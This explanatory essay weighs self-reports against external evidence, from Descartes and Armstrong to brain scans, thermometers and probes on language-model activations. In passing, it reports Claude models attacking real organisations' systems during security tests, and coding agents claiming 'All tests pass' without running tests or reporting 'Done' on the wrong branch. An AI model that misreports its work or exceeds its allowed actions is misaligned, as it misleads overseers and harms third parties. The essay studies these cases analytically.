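# When should external evidence override a system's account of itself?

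## Self-reports, instruments and what it means to override

In July 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organisations' real computer systems during security tests. Its post, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributed most of this to the models' mistaken belief that the live targets were part of a simulation. Within six weeks Anthropic said it was no longer confident in that explanation, and wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

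The problem is much older than AI. A patient complains of severe pain but the brain scan looks normal, or a survey respondent denies a prejudice that a reaction-time test seems to detect. In each case somebody has to weigh a *self-report* against *external evidence*. A self-report is a statement by a system, whether a person or a machine, about its own state, reasons, actions or experience. External evidence is evidence about the system that does not depend on taking the self-report as true, such as an instrument reading, a log of commands, an experiment on the system's behaviour or the word of an outside observer.

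Self-reports get special standing mostly because speakers seem better placed than anyone else to know their own states. *Introspection* is learning about one's own current states by a route that others do not have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives three conditions that few philosophers dispute: the process yields judgments about a mind, about one's own mind only, and about what is going on in it now or was a moment ago. Someone who learns that she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror has not introspected, since anyone else in the room could have learned it the same way. A report about what one did yesterday, or why, falls outside the third condition. It draws on memory and inference, so any authority introspection has does not automatically extend to it.

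*Privileged access* is a system's advantage over an outside observer in knowing its own states. Li's *Introspective Interpretability* defines this for AI models by comparing a model with a second one that gets the same training and computing resources and can see the first one's inputs and outputs. The first model has privileged access if it explains itself more accurately than the second model explains it.

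### How a language model produces a report

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes a text and returns, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A program picks one fragment according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again on the longer text. A three-hundred-word reply takes several hundred rounds. Developers first fit the function to huge amounts of human writing, then adjust it so that its continuations are useful answers. When a model works as an *agent*, surrounding software treats some of the output as commands, runs them and adds the results to the text.

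In each round, the model turns every fragment of the text into a list of numbers, often thousands long, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every list, partly based on the lists at earlier positions. The list at one layer and one position is called an *activation*, and it represents the model's internal state at that point.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. This text can affect the answer or action, because everything the model writes later depends on the text already there. But the model generates it the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process compares the written reasons with the computation that settles the answer. A chain of thought therefore counts as a self-report whenever someone uses it as evidence of why a model acted. Anthropic treats it that way, saying that reading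 the chain of thought and asking follow-up questions both depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting this honestly.

Researchers can also examine a model through its activations, without relying on its words. The simplest instrument is a *probe*, a small classifier that detects a property from activations. To train one, researchers collect activations from cases with and without the property, then fit a weight to each number in an activation so that the weighted sum falls above a threshold for one group and below it for the other. They then test the probe on activations that weren't used in the fitting. If it sorts these well above chance, the activations carry information about the property, though the model may not use it. More elaborate tools include natural language autoencoders, which are pairs of models where one turns an activation into a written description and the other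 rebuilds the activation from that description.

A model's description of itself is one of its outputs. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, concludes that such "explanations" are not explanations because they do not accurately reflect the mechanical process behind the output. This is a fair warning about current models, but the conclusion does not follow merely from the fact that a report is an output. Human speech is an output of the brain that it sometimes describes. A fuel gauge is part of the car, and drivers rely on it because the fuel level moves the needle. For a self-report, too, it matters whether the state described affects the report. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), whose definition *Don't Ask* (2026) cites, accordingly count a report as introspection only if it is causally connected to the state it describes, however introspective its language sounds.

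The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed heterophenomenology as a way of handling reports whose connection to the facts is still unknown. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarises it, the investigator treats the report as data about what the subject believes of its own states, and uses other methods to determine whether the states are as described.

### What a report can be about

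Reports about actions are the easiest to check, because actions tend to leave traces. People can still get them wrong. The psychologist Daniel Wegner found that people can come to believe they had no control over movements they had made themselves, as happens with Ouija boards. Among AI systems, the standard example is the coding agent. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' claims with their session logs. One agent reported "All tests pass," but it had never run the tests. Its log held twelve actions, and every command it executed was a text search over the test files.

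Other reports describe each step correctly but misstate what the steps achieved. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work to a branch and reported "Done". The agent had created that branch in the main repository, but the pull request the user wanted updated was tracking a different branch in a contributor's copy. Finding this error requires comparing the log with the user's request.

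*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a count by Tang and colleagues, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes found in 20,574 coding-agent sessions. Because this is a share of the episodes, it does not mean that agents misreported their work in more than a fifth of sessions.

Reports about why a person chose something or a model gave some answer are harder to check, because logs don't record causes. The classic human evidence comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Michael Gazzaniga showed a chicken claw only to one such patient's left hemisphere, which controls speech, and a snow scene only to the right. The patient's right hand then pointed to a picture of a chicken and his left hand to a snow shovel. His left hemisphere had not seen the snow scene, but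 when asked why he had made these choices, he answered fluently that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

Li imagines a medical AI model that diagnoses acid reflux and, when a doctor asks why, cites symptoms. Suppose its diagnoses actually tend to follow whatever the user has suggested. The explanation is then *plausible* (it sounds reasonable) but not *faithful* (it doesn't match what caused the output). One could test for this by rerunning the case without the suggestion and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

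A report may also concern a current internal state, such as an attitude, a degree of confidence or a disturbance. Some people deny a racial prejudice that implicit measures seem to detect. In the Implicit Association Test, White respondents tend to be slower when the task pairs dark-skinned faces with positive words. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes criticism of the test for inconsistent results from one sitting to the next and weak correlation with other measures of racism, and philosophers disagree over whether it measures a belief at all.

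The comparable experiment on models is cleaner, since the experimenters create the state themselves. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), they applied real and sham interventions to the computation of eight models and asked the models to report on them. The reports were indistinguishable from guessing. Probes on the same activations detected the intervention with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

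External evidence is weakest against reports of what it is like, if anything, to be in a state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no behavioural or physiological measure of pain is generally thought capable of overriding a patient's report of current pain, and when the two conflict, it is by no means clear that the physiological marker is more accurate. AI models deny being sentient, and Kaiser and Enderby (2026), reviewed in *Don't Ask*, trained classifiers on activations to look for signs that these denials were untruthful, but found no clear evidence that they were. Even a clear result would not have settled whether the models are sentient, because such a classifier can only indicate whether a model's words match what it internally represents as true, and a model could be sincere but mistaken.

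### How a report comes to be false

Suppose the external evidence is good and the report is false. There are at least three explanations, and testing each one requires different further evidence.

The system may have had *no access* to the fact. Gazzaniga's patient is the clearest human case, and the masked-introspection experiment provides strong evidence of it in models. To test for this, an investigator varies the state and checks whether the reports change with it. A null result could also mean that the test is too insensitive, so the test needs a control. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, the control was a model specially trained for this kind of intervention, which distinguished real interventions from sham ones almost perfectly under the same procedure. Access can also be partial. One of the models without that training gave yes-or-no answers at exactly chance level, but its confidence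 in those answers carried some information about the intervention.

The complementary test keeps a model's state fixed and changes only the wording around it. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) does this and finds that models describe their own state differently when the situation is framed differently, even though their functional state stays the same. But a change in the report does not always mean that the state stayed the same. When Coda-Forno and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts designed to induce anxiety, the models reported more anxiety and most of them also gave more biased answers, so something besides the wording of the report had changed.

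In a *biased reading*, the system has the relevant evidence, but something skews its interpretation. When experimenters get people to describe a dull task as enjoyable, those people later report liking it more than others do. The effect largely disappears if the experimenters pay them well to lie. (Researchers disagree about whether the attitude itself changes or only the report of it.) A probe that finds the information inside the system is of little use here, because a biased reader has the information too. It is more useful to present the same evidence without the context that may be skewing the interpretation, as Anthropic did when it showed separate copies of its model the evidence from one of the July incidents piece by piece.

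*Deliberate deception* means that the system represents the truth but says something else in order to mislead. A false statement and a contrary log are not enough to establish this. *MCAIR* (2026), which proposes a way to detect false completion reports, treats them as a mismatch between the report and the observed run "rather than as evidence of intentional deception". *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* likewise allows that an agent may well have believed it had reached the state it described. Evidence for deception has to show that the system held the true belief at the time. It also helps to know whether the answer changes with the audience or with what the speaker stands to gain. Deception is hard to distinguish from error even in people. Someone who denies a prejudice may not know of it, or may know and want to hide it, and a low correlation between a questionnaire and a reaction-time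 test is consistent with both.

### Overriding and discounting

*Overriding* a self-report means concluding or acting against it because other evidence outweighs it, while *discounting* it only means giving it less weight.

Overriding a report in belief means concluding that it is false, and the conclusion should specify which part. The agent that reported "All tests pass" without having run any implied that it had run them, and the log justifies concluding that it had not. But the log doesn't show whether the tests would pass, so the literal claim is unsupported but not refuted.

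An engineer who reads that log can still refuse to release the code until she has run the tests herself. She is then overriding the report in action, which can be right even if she thinks the report is probably true, because rerunning the tests takes little effort and releasing broken code could cause serious problems. In the July case, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found suspicious transcripts, before it had a settled view of what the models believed. It also judged that one model's conduct fell short "regardless of what it believed about its environment". Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* dates the reassessment to 9 September. The reassessment changed the company's account of the belief, but neither the halt nor the criticism had depended on that account. People can also act on a report they doubt. A doctor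 who doubts a patient's report of pain, for example, may reasonably treat the pain anyway.

Discounting a report takes less evidence than either kind of overriding, because it can rest on how the report came about and needs no contrary reading. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons to discount what models say about their inner lives. Their training text is full of human descriptions of experience, so a model can produce such descriptions without any link to its own condition. And on the view that a chatbot plays a role, the same model can play a character that claims to be conscious or one that denies it. If that is right, a model's claim to be conscious is very little evidence that it is, but discounting the claim gives no reason to think the model isn't conscious. Someone who discounts it completely should be as unsure as before the model spoke, and should treat a denial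 from the same model in the same way.

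## Does the subject of a state have the last word on it?

Overriding and discounting both assume that outside evidence can count against a self-report. Many philosophers have denied this for reports of current mental states. Descartes thought he could be wrong about whether he saw a light but not about whether he seemed to see one, and Locke and Hume held similar views. On the strongest version, a patient can't be wrong about being in pain, so no scan could justify a doctor in concluding that she isn't. Weaker versions allow that the patient may be wrong but deny that the doctor could ever show it.

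### Three claims to authority

Alston (1971), in *Varieties of Privileged Access*, separates claims that philosophers had tended to run together. Suppose a woman sincerely believes that she feels elated. From strongest to weakest, the claims are:

1. *Infallibility*: it is logically impossible for her belief to be false.
2. *Indubitability*: it is logically impossible for anyone to have any grounds for doubting her belief.
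3. *Incorrigibility*: it is logically impossible for anyone else to show that her belief is false.

A belief is indubitable in this sense if there can be no grounds for doubting it, which is different from a person being unable to doubt it. As Alston points out, small children often can't imagine that their parents are wrong, but that doesn't make the children better informed.

Incorrigibility leaves room for error, and even for good reasons to suspect it. A. J. Ayer, whom Alston quotes, accepted that a speaker might be wrong about his present thoughts and feelings but held that "his word is sovereign". In a close variant, *The limits of self-knowledge* calls a sincere statement about one's current mental state incorrigible if, necessarily, no one ever has "overriding reason" to think it false. So incorrigibility is the claim that has to go if overriding is ever to be legitimate, and showing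 that people can be mistaken about their own minds isn't enough to refute it. (Alston notes that some philosophers see no significant difference between an error that nobody else could expose and no error at all.)

Even if the woman were infallible in everything she believed about her moods, she could still have moods she hadn't noticed. Alston uses "omniscience" for the further claim that a person cannot be ignorant of any of her current mental states.

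Incorrigibility is more plausible for some kinds of state than for others. Alston's counterexample for beliefs and desires is a mother who keeps her daughter from going out in society because she fears a rival, but who sincerely says she only wants to protect the girl. Other people may have substantial grounds for doubting her and, by realistic standards of proof, may sometimes be able to show that she is mistaken. Alston finds the case for incorrigibility stronger for sensations and passing thoughts, though he doesn't consider the matter settled.

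He also describes a case where a person's beliefs about his own attitudes are incorrigible but unjustified. Psychoanalysis might show that a father has a general tendency to deceive himself about his attitudes towards his daughter. Outsiders could then discount everything he told them about those attitudes, even if nobody could show that any particular belief was false.

Alston himself suggests a more modest privilege called *self-warrant*, under which anyone who believes she is in a certain mental state is automatically justified in believing it, though she may be wrong. One advantage is that outsiders can apply it, because it is usually easier to find out whether someone believes he has a thought than whether he really has it. But the self-deceiving father seems to be a counterexample to self-warrant too, at least for attitudes. This leaves a presumption in favour of the speaker, which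 evidence can weaken.

### Could the belief simply be false?

In his 1963 paper "Is Introspective Knowledge Incorrigible?", the philosopher David Armstrong asked whether beliefs about one's own mental states can be false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he used "incorrigible" for what Alston calls infallible. In 1962, Kurt Baier had argued that if mental states are physical, a person could be wrong about being in pain. Many philosophers at the time would have counted that against materialism. Armstrong, a materialist, accepted that such mistakes are possible.

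Armstrong's best-known argument is that pain and the belief that one is in pain are distinct states, so either could in principle occur without the other. Someone could then have the belief without the pain, and the belief would be false. Armstrong thought of introspection as the brain scanning itself, and a scanner can malfunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that if a state merely causes the belief about it, a stroke or clever neurosurgery could break the connection, however reliable it normally is.

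Critics have objected to the step from "distinct" to "could occur separately". John and John's father are distinct people, yet if John's father exists at some time, it follows that John does too. This objection seems to depend on describing the man as John's father, since that same man could have never had children. To block Armstrong's argument, critics would have to show that the belief, considered in itself, includes the state.

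Some philosophers claim that the subject of a state has the last word on it. According to *Introspection and Distinctness*, Sydney Shoemaker argued against Armstrong that introspective beliefs are not distinct from the states they are about. The idea works well for some thoughts, because nobody can think "I am thinking of a pink elephant" without thinking of a pink elephant. David Chalmers and Brie Gertler have defended something similar for experience, but only for judgments tied directly to the experience. Gertler's example is the judgment that *this* property is present in me now, where "this" picks out whatever the experience is like.

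A judgment like "this is present in me now" is hard to get wrong because it hardly describes anything. Pauen (2023), in *Mental measurement and the introspective privilege*, objects that such judgments risk being trivial and are in any case too rare and too specific to protect most reports, particularly in experiments. *It hurts*, *it looks red* and *it is worse than yesterday* all classify the experience under a general concept, and Alston mentions the old argument that applying a general concept to a particular case always leaves room for error. Chalmers and Gertler may well be right about their narrow class of judgments, but a doctor needs to know whether the patient is in pain, and she can't learn that from a judgment of this kind.

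Armstrong also argued from the time it takes to say "I am in pain now". At the start of the sentence, the speaker can't be certain that the pain will last to the end of it, and at the end he is relying on memory for how it began. It is also unclear which moment "now" refers to. A defender of infallibility can reply that only the instantaneous judgment behind the sentence is infallible. But other people get only the sentence, so this reply doesn't support the authority of reports.

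All this shows that error is possible. It doesn't show that error is common, or that anyone else could detect it.

### A custom that could lapse

Richard Rorty's 1970 paper "Incorrigibility as the Mark of the Mental" explained incorrigibility in the proper sense without giving the mind any special nature. Tortoreto (2024), in *Privileged Accessibility as Incorrigibility*, discusses a definition on which a belief is incorrigible if there is no accepted procedure for correcting it. On this definition, a report of a passing thought is final because the community has no accepted practice of overruling such reports, much as a referee's decision is final because the rules of the game make it so.

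Rorty also proposed that people adopted the custom because, when someone's behaviour suggested one thought and he reported another, they found that believing him made better sense of his behaviour as a whole. Rorty applied the strict definition to mental events such as thoughts and sensations. He considered beliefs, desires, moods and intentions only *almost* incorrigible, since people sometimes overrule each other about those.

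The custom of giving reports of thoughts and sensations a special status could end if brain science came up with a better procedure and people accepted it. Since Rorty had made that status the mark of the mental, he concluded that science could eliminate the mental altogether in this way. Replying to critics in 1974, he compared this to a change in the law on capital crimes, after which one might want to say that there used to be crimes that deserved death and there no longer are any. When one critic complained that his account failed to capture the certainty people have about their own minds, Rorty answered that he had designed it not to capture that. He thought the quest for certainty had given a bad name to useful notions such as "knowledge" and "truth".

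One can accept Rorty's claim that deference is a custom without accepting his conclusion about the mental. People could start correcting each other's pain reports and still have pains. A more serious problem is that describing who gets the last word doesn't settle who ought to get it. Alston makes this point against Norman Malcolm, who thought the meaning of "pain" makes it senseless to speak of someone doubting whether he is in pain. Alston replies that even if our language works that way, we still have to ask whether it is well founded. The same question applies to Rorty's custom. If people adopted it because believing speakers worked better than overruling them, an instrument with a better track record would be a reason to change it.

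### The autocerebroscope

In 1966 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a thought experiment about an *autocerebroscope*, an instrument that shows a person his own brain activity while he is having an experience. Meehl used the thought experiment to examine his colleague Herbert Feigl's thesis that mental states are identical with brain states. It also directly tests incorrigibility, because we can imagine a reliable brain instrument contradicting a sincere report.

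Suppose that in thousands of trials one pattern of brain activity has accompanied reports of seeing red, and another reports of seeing green. A man looks at a patch of colour and says he sees green, but his brain scan shows the pattern for red.

The instrument may be faulty, in which case a second instrument of a different design should disagree with it. The supposed law connecting pattern and experience may be false, or may not hold for him, in which case the mismatch should recur in other people or in his later trials. He may no longer know what "green" means, which one could check by asking him to match the patch to a sample without naming it. Or he may be experiencing red while the process that should inform him of it has failed. Damage between the colour areas of his brain and the areas involved in judgment and speech would support this last explanation.

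If the man's reports are incorrigible, no combination of such findings could show that he is wrong. That is hard to believe once the instrument has passed every check and someone has found the damage, and the man himself might be persuaded. Defenders of incorrigibility can still say that a single sincere "green" refutes the law, however many trials supported it, but they would then have to explain why the mismatch appears only in a person with this particular injury.

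The example is persuasive because it assumes that the instrument is already reliable. Meehl could imagine a reliable instrument, but anyone who builds one has to show that it is reliable, and the obvious way is to compare its readings with what people say.

Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett imagined a similar confrontation between a patient and two neuroscientists, but in this one most people sympathize with the patient. He says that an apple looks grey to him. The neuroscientists insist that he is conscious of its redness, because they have detected recurrent processing (signals travelling back from later stages of vision to earlier ones) in the colour areas of his brain. The patient asks whether his seeing no red suggests instead that recurrent processing isn't sufficient for consciousness.

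He has a good point. A brain reading doesn't automatically outrank a report. The neuroscientists have one measure, and whether it indicates consciousness is what is in dispute. In the autocerebroscope case, by contrast, thousands of other trials support the law about red and green, and further checks point the same way.

### What makes an observer better placed

Philosophers of scientific observation, working mostly from physics and biology, have developed fairly clear criteria for when one source is in a better position than another. These are whether there is a causal route from the object to the observation, whether the observer is known to be reliable, and whether the observation is independent of what it is supposed to test.

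Dudley Shapere's 1982 example of a causal route starts at the centre of the sun. Light produced there takes many thousands of years to get out, and matter absorbs and re-emits it so often on the way that little information about the core survives. Neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with anything, come straight through and reach the earth in about eight minutes. Physicists caught a few in a tank of cleaning fluid at the bottom of a gold mine and called this direct observation of the sun's core. Shapere agreed, because on his account an observation is direct if information travels from the object to a suitable receptor without interference.

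This is a problem for the usual argument that introspection should prevail because it is so close to its object. The tank is 150 million kilometres from the sun and still better placed than a telescope trained on the sun's surface. Interference matters more than distance, and ruling it out requires knowing the route the signal takes. People feel "right up next to" their own mental states, but Alston thought we were "in almost total ignorance" of how beliefs about those states arise, so we could not deny that there are intermediate steps where things could go wrong. Pauen adds that an indirect method can be better than a direct one if its causal mechanism is well understood and easy to control. Scientists, for example, once defined the metre by the length of a metal bar and now define it by the distance light travels in a tiny fraction of a second.

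Shapere's criterion is hard to apply to experience because it requires theories of the source, the transmission and the receptor. Physicists had all three for solar neutrinos, but there is much less theory to rely on when judging either a report of experience or a brain scan.

Even when it is unclear how a subject arrives at its reports, we can still check how accurate its past reports have been. Jack and Roepstorff (2003), in *Why Trust the Subject?*, ask three questions about any measure, including a report. Is it reliable, giving the same results on different occasions and with different people? Is it consistent, giving the same results when the method changes, for instance from pressing a button to describing the experience freely? And is it valid, reflecting what it is supposed to measure? Reliability and consistency are fairly easy to test. Validity is harder, because a measure can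 give the same results under every method and still measure the wrong thing.

The answer also depends on what the report is taken to be about. Jack and Roepstorff discuss experiments in which people looked at a picture and later described how vividly they remembered it. Some said the memory was as clear as if the picture were still in front of them, but they recalled no more of it correctly than people with only hazy images. The reports were poor evidence of accuracy, and many psychologists dismissed them. But the subjects had been describing how the memory looked to them, and they may have been right about that. The mistake could lie in the common belief that vivid memories are accurate. Jack and Roepstorff suggest checking whether reported vividness goes with activity in visual areas of the brain. In a related experiment with hard-to-see images, it did, even when people misidentified the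 image.

Ian Hacking's work on microscopes shows the value of independent evidence. Under an electron microscope, blood platelets appear to contain small dark bodies, but the instrument could be producing them. Biologists looked at the same platelets with a fluorescence microscope, which works on quite different physical principles, and found the bodies in the same places. It would be a strange coincidence if two unrelated processes created identical illusions. But Hacking's argument works only if the two instruments have different ways of going wrong. If researchers fit two brain measures to the same set of reports, the measures may agree simply because they share the errors in those reports.

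### When the observer is also the thing observed

The nineteenth-century French philosopher Auguste Comte thought it was impossible in principle to introspect on one's own reasoning. He argued that a thinker can't split in two, with one half reasoning while the other watches. The same organ would have to be both observer and observed, so no observation could take place. He made an exception for the passions because he believed they were in a different organ from the intellect.

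That exception reveals that the objection depends on anatomy. A brain has many parts, some of which might monitor others, so Comte hasn't shown that self-observation is impossible. His argument still leaves the problem that attending to a state may change it. Franz Brentano gave the example of anger, which has already cooled a little in anyone calm enough to study it.

John Stuart Mill replied in 1865 that we needn't observe a mental act while it is going on, because we can remember it the moment after. He thought people got most of their best knowledge of their own thinking this way. Relying on memory avoids the disturbance but introduces its own errors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilhelm Wundt, who founded one of the first psychological laboratories, pointed out that people can't discover in a memory anything they failed to retain from the original experience,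 and that association can add things that weren't in it.

Later researchers have reduced the first problem without removing it. Russell Hurlburt gives people beepers that go off at unpredictable moments and asks them what was in their minds just before the beep. They have no warning, so they can't have been watching themselves, and they have very little time to forget. But they still report the experience after it has happened, so the report depends on memory.

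Wundt preferred to have trained observers attend to simple experiences as they happened, because he thought seeing red is much the same whether or not one is studying it. This worked reasonably well for the limits of perception. But the observers never agreed on other questions, most famously whether people can think without mental images. By the 1910s the behaviourists were citing such disputes as a reason to give up introspection altogether.

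Gualtiero Piccinini treats people in experiments as self-measuring instruments, which makes Comte's puzzle look less strange. The experimenter reads a subject's report as she would read a dial, and the resulting data are as public as any other. In general, there is nothing odd about a device that registers its own state. A mercury thermometer, strictly speaking, registers the temperature of its own mercury, which has settled to that of the surroundings.

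People check a thermometer against known temperatures before they trust it, but Piccinini's proposal leaves open how to do the same for a person. Pauen reports that Piccinini thinks introspective claims can be validated like other evidence, while Alvin Goldman, who also regards introspection as reliable, denies that anyone can validate them. Jack and Roepstorff write that scientists mostly rely on instruments that they built themselves and whose limits they understand, whereas the best available instrument for measuring experience depends on processes inside the subject. They think we might be entitled to trust it absolutely if we understood those processes in detail. Because we don't, we have to test its record case by case.

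### Looking for the best explanation

Pauen answers the claim that self-reports are incorrigible by arguing that there is usually more evidence than one report and one outside measurement. One can then ask which explanation best accounts for all the evidence, including the report, and sometimes that explanation makes the report false. According to Pauen, people misunderstand these conflicts because they imagine only two pieces of evidence that contradict each other, which would seem to require a general rule about which kind ranks higher.

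His main example is Anton's syndrome, a rare disorder in which people who are blind insist that they can see. When a psychiatrist holds out his left hand for such a patient to shake, the patient holds out his right. He says that the psychiatrist is wearing a tie when he isn't, and that the room has a window when it has none. Scans show severe damage to the visual cortex.

Of three possible explanations, the one that fits best is that the patient is blind and *confabulating*, which means producing a false account without intending to deceive. He fills in the scene from general knowledge and believes what he says. This explanation fits his claim to see, his mistakes, the damage and the content of his reports, and neuroscientists can partly explain how the damage leads to confabulation. If he could see, that would account for his claim, but not for his mistakes or the damage. If he were blind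 and honestly describing hallucinations, that would fit all three, but not the content of his reports. Blind people who do hallucinate, as in Charles Bonnet syndrome, report what they are experiencing, whereas Anton's patients say what anyone might guess about an examination room.

The case against the patient is stronger on some points than on others. "I can see" is partly a claim about an ability, and the missed handshake is good evidence against that without any neuroscience. It may also be a claim to be having visual experiences, which is what defenders of incorrigibility mainly care about. The conclusion that the patient is wrong about this depends on the stereotyped descriptions and on what is known about the brain damage, and Pauen concedes that someone could still argue that the patient is hallucinating. The next step would be to look for brain activity that distinguishes people who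 are hallucinating from people who aren't. That may fail, but whether the patient is having visual experiences is still an ordinary empirical question, and incorrigibility implies that it couldn't be one.

The same method can also support the report. Suppose a soldier with a severe wound says he feels no pain. Under great stress, mechanisms in the spinal cord can stop pain signals from reaching the brain, so his report fits what one would expect in his situation. An observer who concludes from the injury alone that he is being brave or is in shock wrongly assumes that such a wound must hurt. A given soldier may still be being stoical, but the injury is poor evidence against his report.

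In both examples the investigator can say what went wrong with the evidence she rejects. Pauen thinks an investigator who dismisses a report should aim to explain how the person came to make a false claim, and one who dismisses a measurement should aim to explain why it was misleading. Such explanations also help with other cases. Once doctors know how stress blocks pain, they will be more careful about inferring pain from injuries in other emergencies, but they needn't doubt that injuries generally hurt.

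Pauen presents this as an ideal, and it would be too strict as an absolute requirement. Gabriel Anton described his patients in 1899, but the neuroscientific explanations Pauen cites date from 2012 and 2020. Doctors working between those dates were surely right to conclude that patients who walked into furniture couldn't see. Lacking an explanation is a reason to be less confident, particularly when the contrary evidence is a single reading, but enough evidence of other kinds can make up for the missing explanation.

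The opposite danger is accepting an explanation of error too easily. "She is repressing it" will fit any denial by Alston's overprotective mother, and the more firmly she denies it, the better it seems to fit. An explanation of error needs support independent of the disagreement it is meant to resolve. The damage in Anton's patients shows up on a scan, and physiologists can study how pain signals are blocked without asking whether any particular soldier is telling the truth.

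When a person's report conflicts with a supposedly objective measure, looking for the source of the error can show that the measure is at fault. Jack and Roepstorff write that for about fifty years, researchers on unconscious perception treated forced choice as the gold standard for whether someone was aware of an image. Subjects had to pick between alternatives even if they said they had seen nothing. They often chose correctly, which researchers took as a sign that their reports were invalid. But information can guide a choice without becoming conscious, so the test was picking up more than awareness. Newer behavioural tests agree much better with what people say.

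Morten Overgaard, a Danish consciousness researcher, has given the defence of introspective privilege that Pauen takes most seriously. Overgaard accepts that reports can be wrong. But brain measures of experience get their meaning from reports, and in his view a method can't overrule the kind of evidence it depends on. This looks like a real difficulty in the case of Anton's syndrome. Doctors know that damage to the visual cortex abolishes visual experience partly from what other patients have said, so it is unclear how they can use the damage to reject what this patient says.

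Pauen replies that those who doubt the patient with Anton's syndrome are relying on one set of reports and rejecting another. Other patients' reports of blindness fit their behaviour and injuries, and the specific reasons to doubt this patient don't apply to them. A historian does something similar when she uses a hundred letters to expose a forged one. Overgaard's argument does rule out rejecting all reports of visual experience while still treating the scan as evidence about it, because without those reports nothing would connect the damaged area to visual experience.

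## How an instrument can outrank the reports it was calibrated on

Even if other people's reports can justify rejecting one patient's, they might still limit how good an instrument can get. Suppose researchers build a pain scanner by adjusting it until its readings match what people say. If people can only tell three degrees of pain apart, the best scanner would apparently reproduce those three degrees. Any finer distinction would look like noise because no report would support it. Pauen calls this the *ceiling problem*. Overgaard thinks the ceiling is real, and that no measure of experience can be more accurate than the reports used to calibrate it.

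If that argument were sound, it would apply to temperature too. People could once judge it only by their sense of warmth, yet modern thermometers are far more accurate than anyone's skin.

### From felt warmth to thermometers

The philosopher of science Hasok Chang, whose history of thermometry Pauen draws on, describes how scientists came to trust thermometers over touch. The earliest instruments were tubes of air or liquid that visibly expanded, with no scale. People had reason to trust them because the level generally rose when things felt hotter. Once people trusted the tubes, they could use them to correct touch in particular cases. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in a bowl of lukewarm water, it will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The tube shows a single level for that water, so it makes more sense to conclude that touch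 is wrong.

To assign numbers to temperatures, scientists needed *fixed points*, events that always happen at the same temperature. They settled on the freezing and boiling of water. A tube without a scale was enough to check whether water always boils at the same temperature, because they could put it in boiling water on different days and see whether the liquid inside rose to the same height. When it didn't, they looked for the cause. Air pressure was one, so they specified the pressure.

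This leaves open what happens between the fixed points. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agree at both ends of the scale can differ by several degrees in the middle, and touch is much too coarse to show which is right. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault avoided this problem by comparing thermometers with each other instead of with anyone's sense of warmth. He reasoned that thermometers of a good type should at least agree among themselves. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass failed this test at high temperatures, while air thermometers did much better. The test can prove that some thermometers of a type are wrong, but not that the type is accurate.

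Pauen finds three strategies in the history of measurement for making an instrument more accurate than what it was calibrated on. One is to remove *confounds*, meaning unwanted influences on a reading. Metal rods lengthen in a warm room, so scientists kept the standard metre at 0 °C. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens worked out from theory that a pendulum would keep better time if it followed a particular curve, and he built a clock that forced it to. He didn't need to check it against a more accurate clock to know that this was an improvement.

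Crude measurements can also help remove a confound, a method Pauen calls leveraging. To correct a thermometer for the expansion of its own glass, researchers need to know how much glass expands per degree. An error of one degree would ruin a measurement made over a single degree, but over 200 degrees it is only half a per cent. They can therefore measure the expansion between a very cold and a very hot temperature and work out the values in between.

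Another strategy is to use *standards*, which are objects or procedures that produce a known quantity. For example, we can check a thermometer by putting it in water that we know is boiling. We can also change a standard and see whether the instrument's reading changes by the right amount. If someone adds a second one-kilogram weight to a scale, the reading should double. A standard may even be indirect, as when scientists defined the unit of electric current by how much silver a current deposits.

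Finally, scientists can improve the standards themselves. Until 1948 the standard for brightness was a candle made to a careful specification from spermaceti, a whale wax, but individual candles still varied. If scientists suspected that something was affecting the flame, they could test for it, then control it or choose a better standard.

### Measuring pain

Pain is a good case for trying these strategies on the mind because researchers can produce it on demand. Tor Wager's group published its *Neurologic Pain Signature* in 2013. They applied painful heat to people and recorded their brain activity with functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. A machine-learning algorithm then found a pattern across pain-related brain areas that accompanied pain. Like a probe on a language model, the signature combines many measurements into one score.

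The researchers needed people's reports to establish and calibrate the instrument. According to Pauen, it can distinguish up to six degrees of heat pain. It also distinguishes heat pain from similar experiences, such as expecting or remembering pain, with a sensitivity and specificity well above 90%. *Sensitivity* is the share of painful episodes that a test detects, and *specificity* is the share of painless ones that it classes as painless.

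The original signature responded only to brain areas that process harmful stimuli, but how much something hurts also depends on what people expect and how much control they think they have. To deal with this confound, Woo and colleagues in 2017 trained a second classifier, SIIPS1, on the variation in reported pain that the signature had left unexplained. The two together were more accurate than the original signature alone.

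Overgaard could point out that Woo's team used reports to measure pain at every step. If people don't notice that a slight change in expectation makes the heat hurt more, researchers can't use their reports to train a classifier to detect it. Pauen's answer is leveraging, in which researchers would train the classifier on very large changes in expectation, whose effects people do notice, then test whether it also distinguishes small ones. If it does, he thinks we would have good reason to believe it was measuring a real difference in experience. That would be some evidence, but the classifier might instead be detecting the changed expectation itself in cases where the change was too slight to affect the pain.

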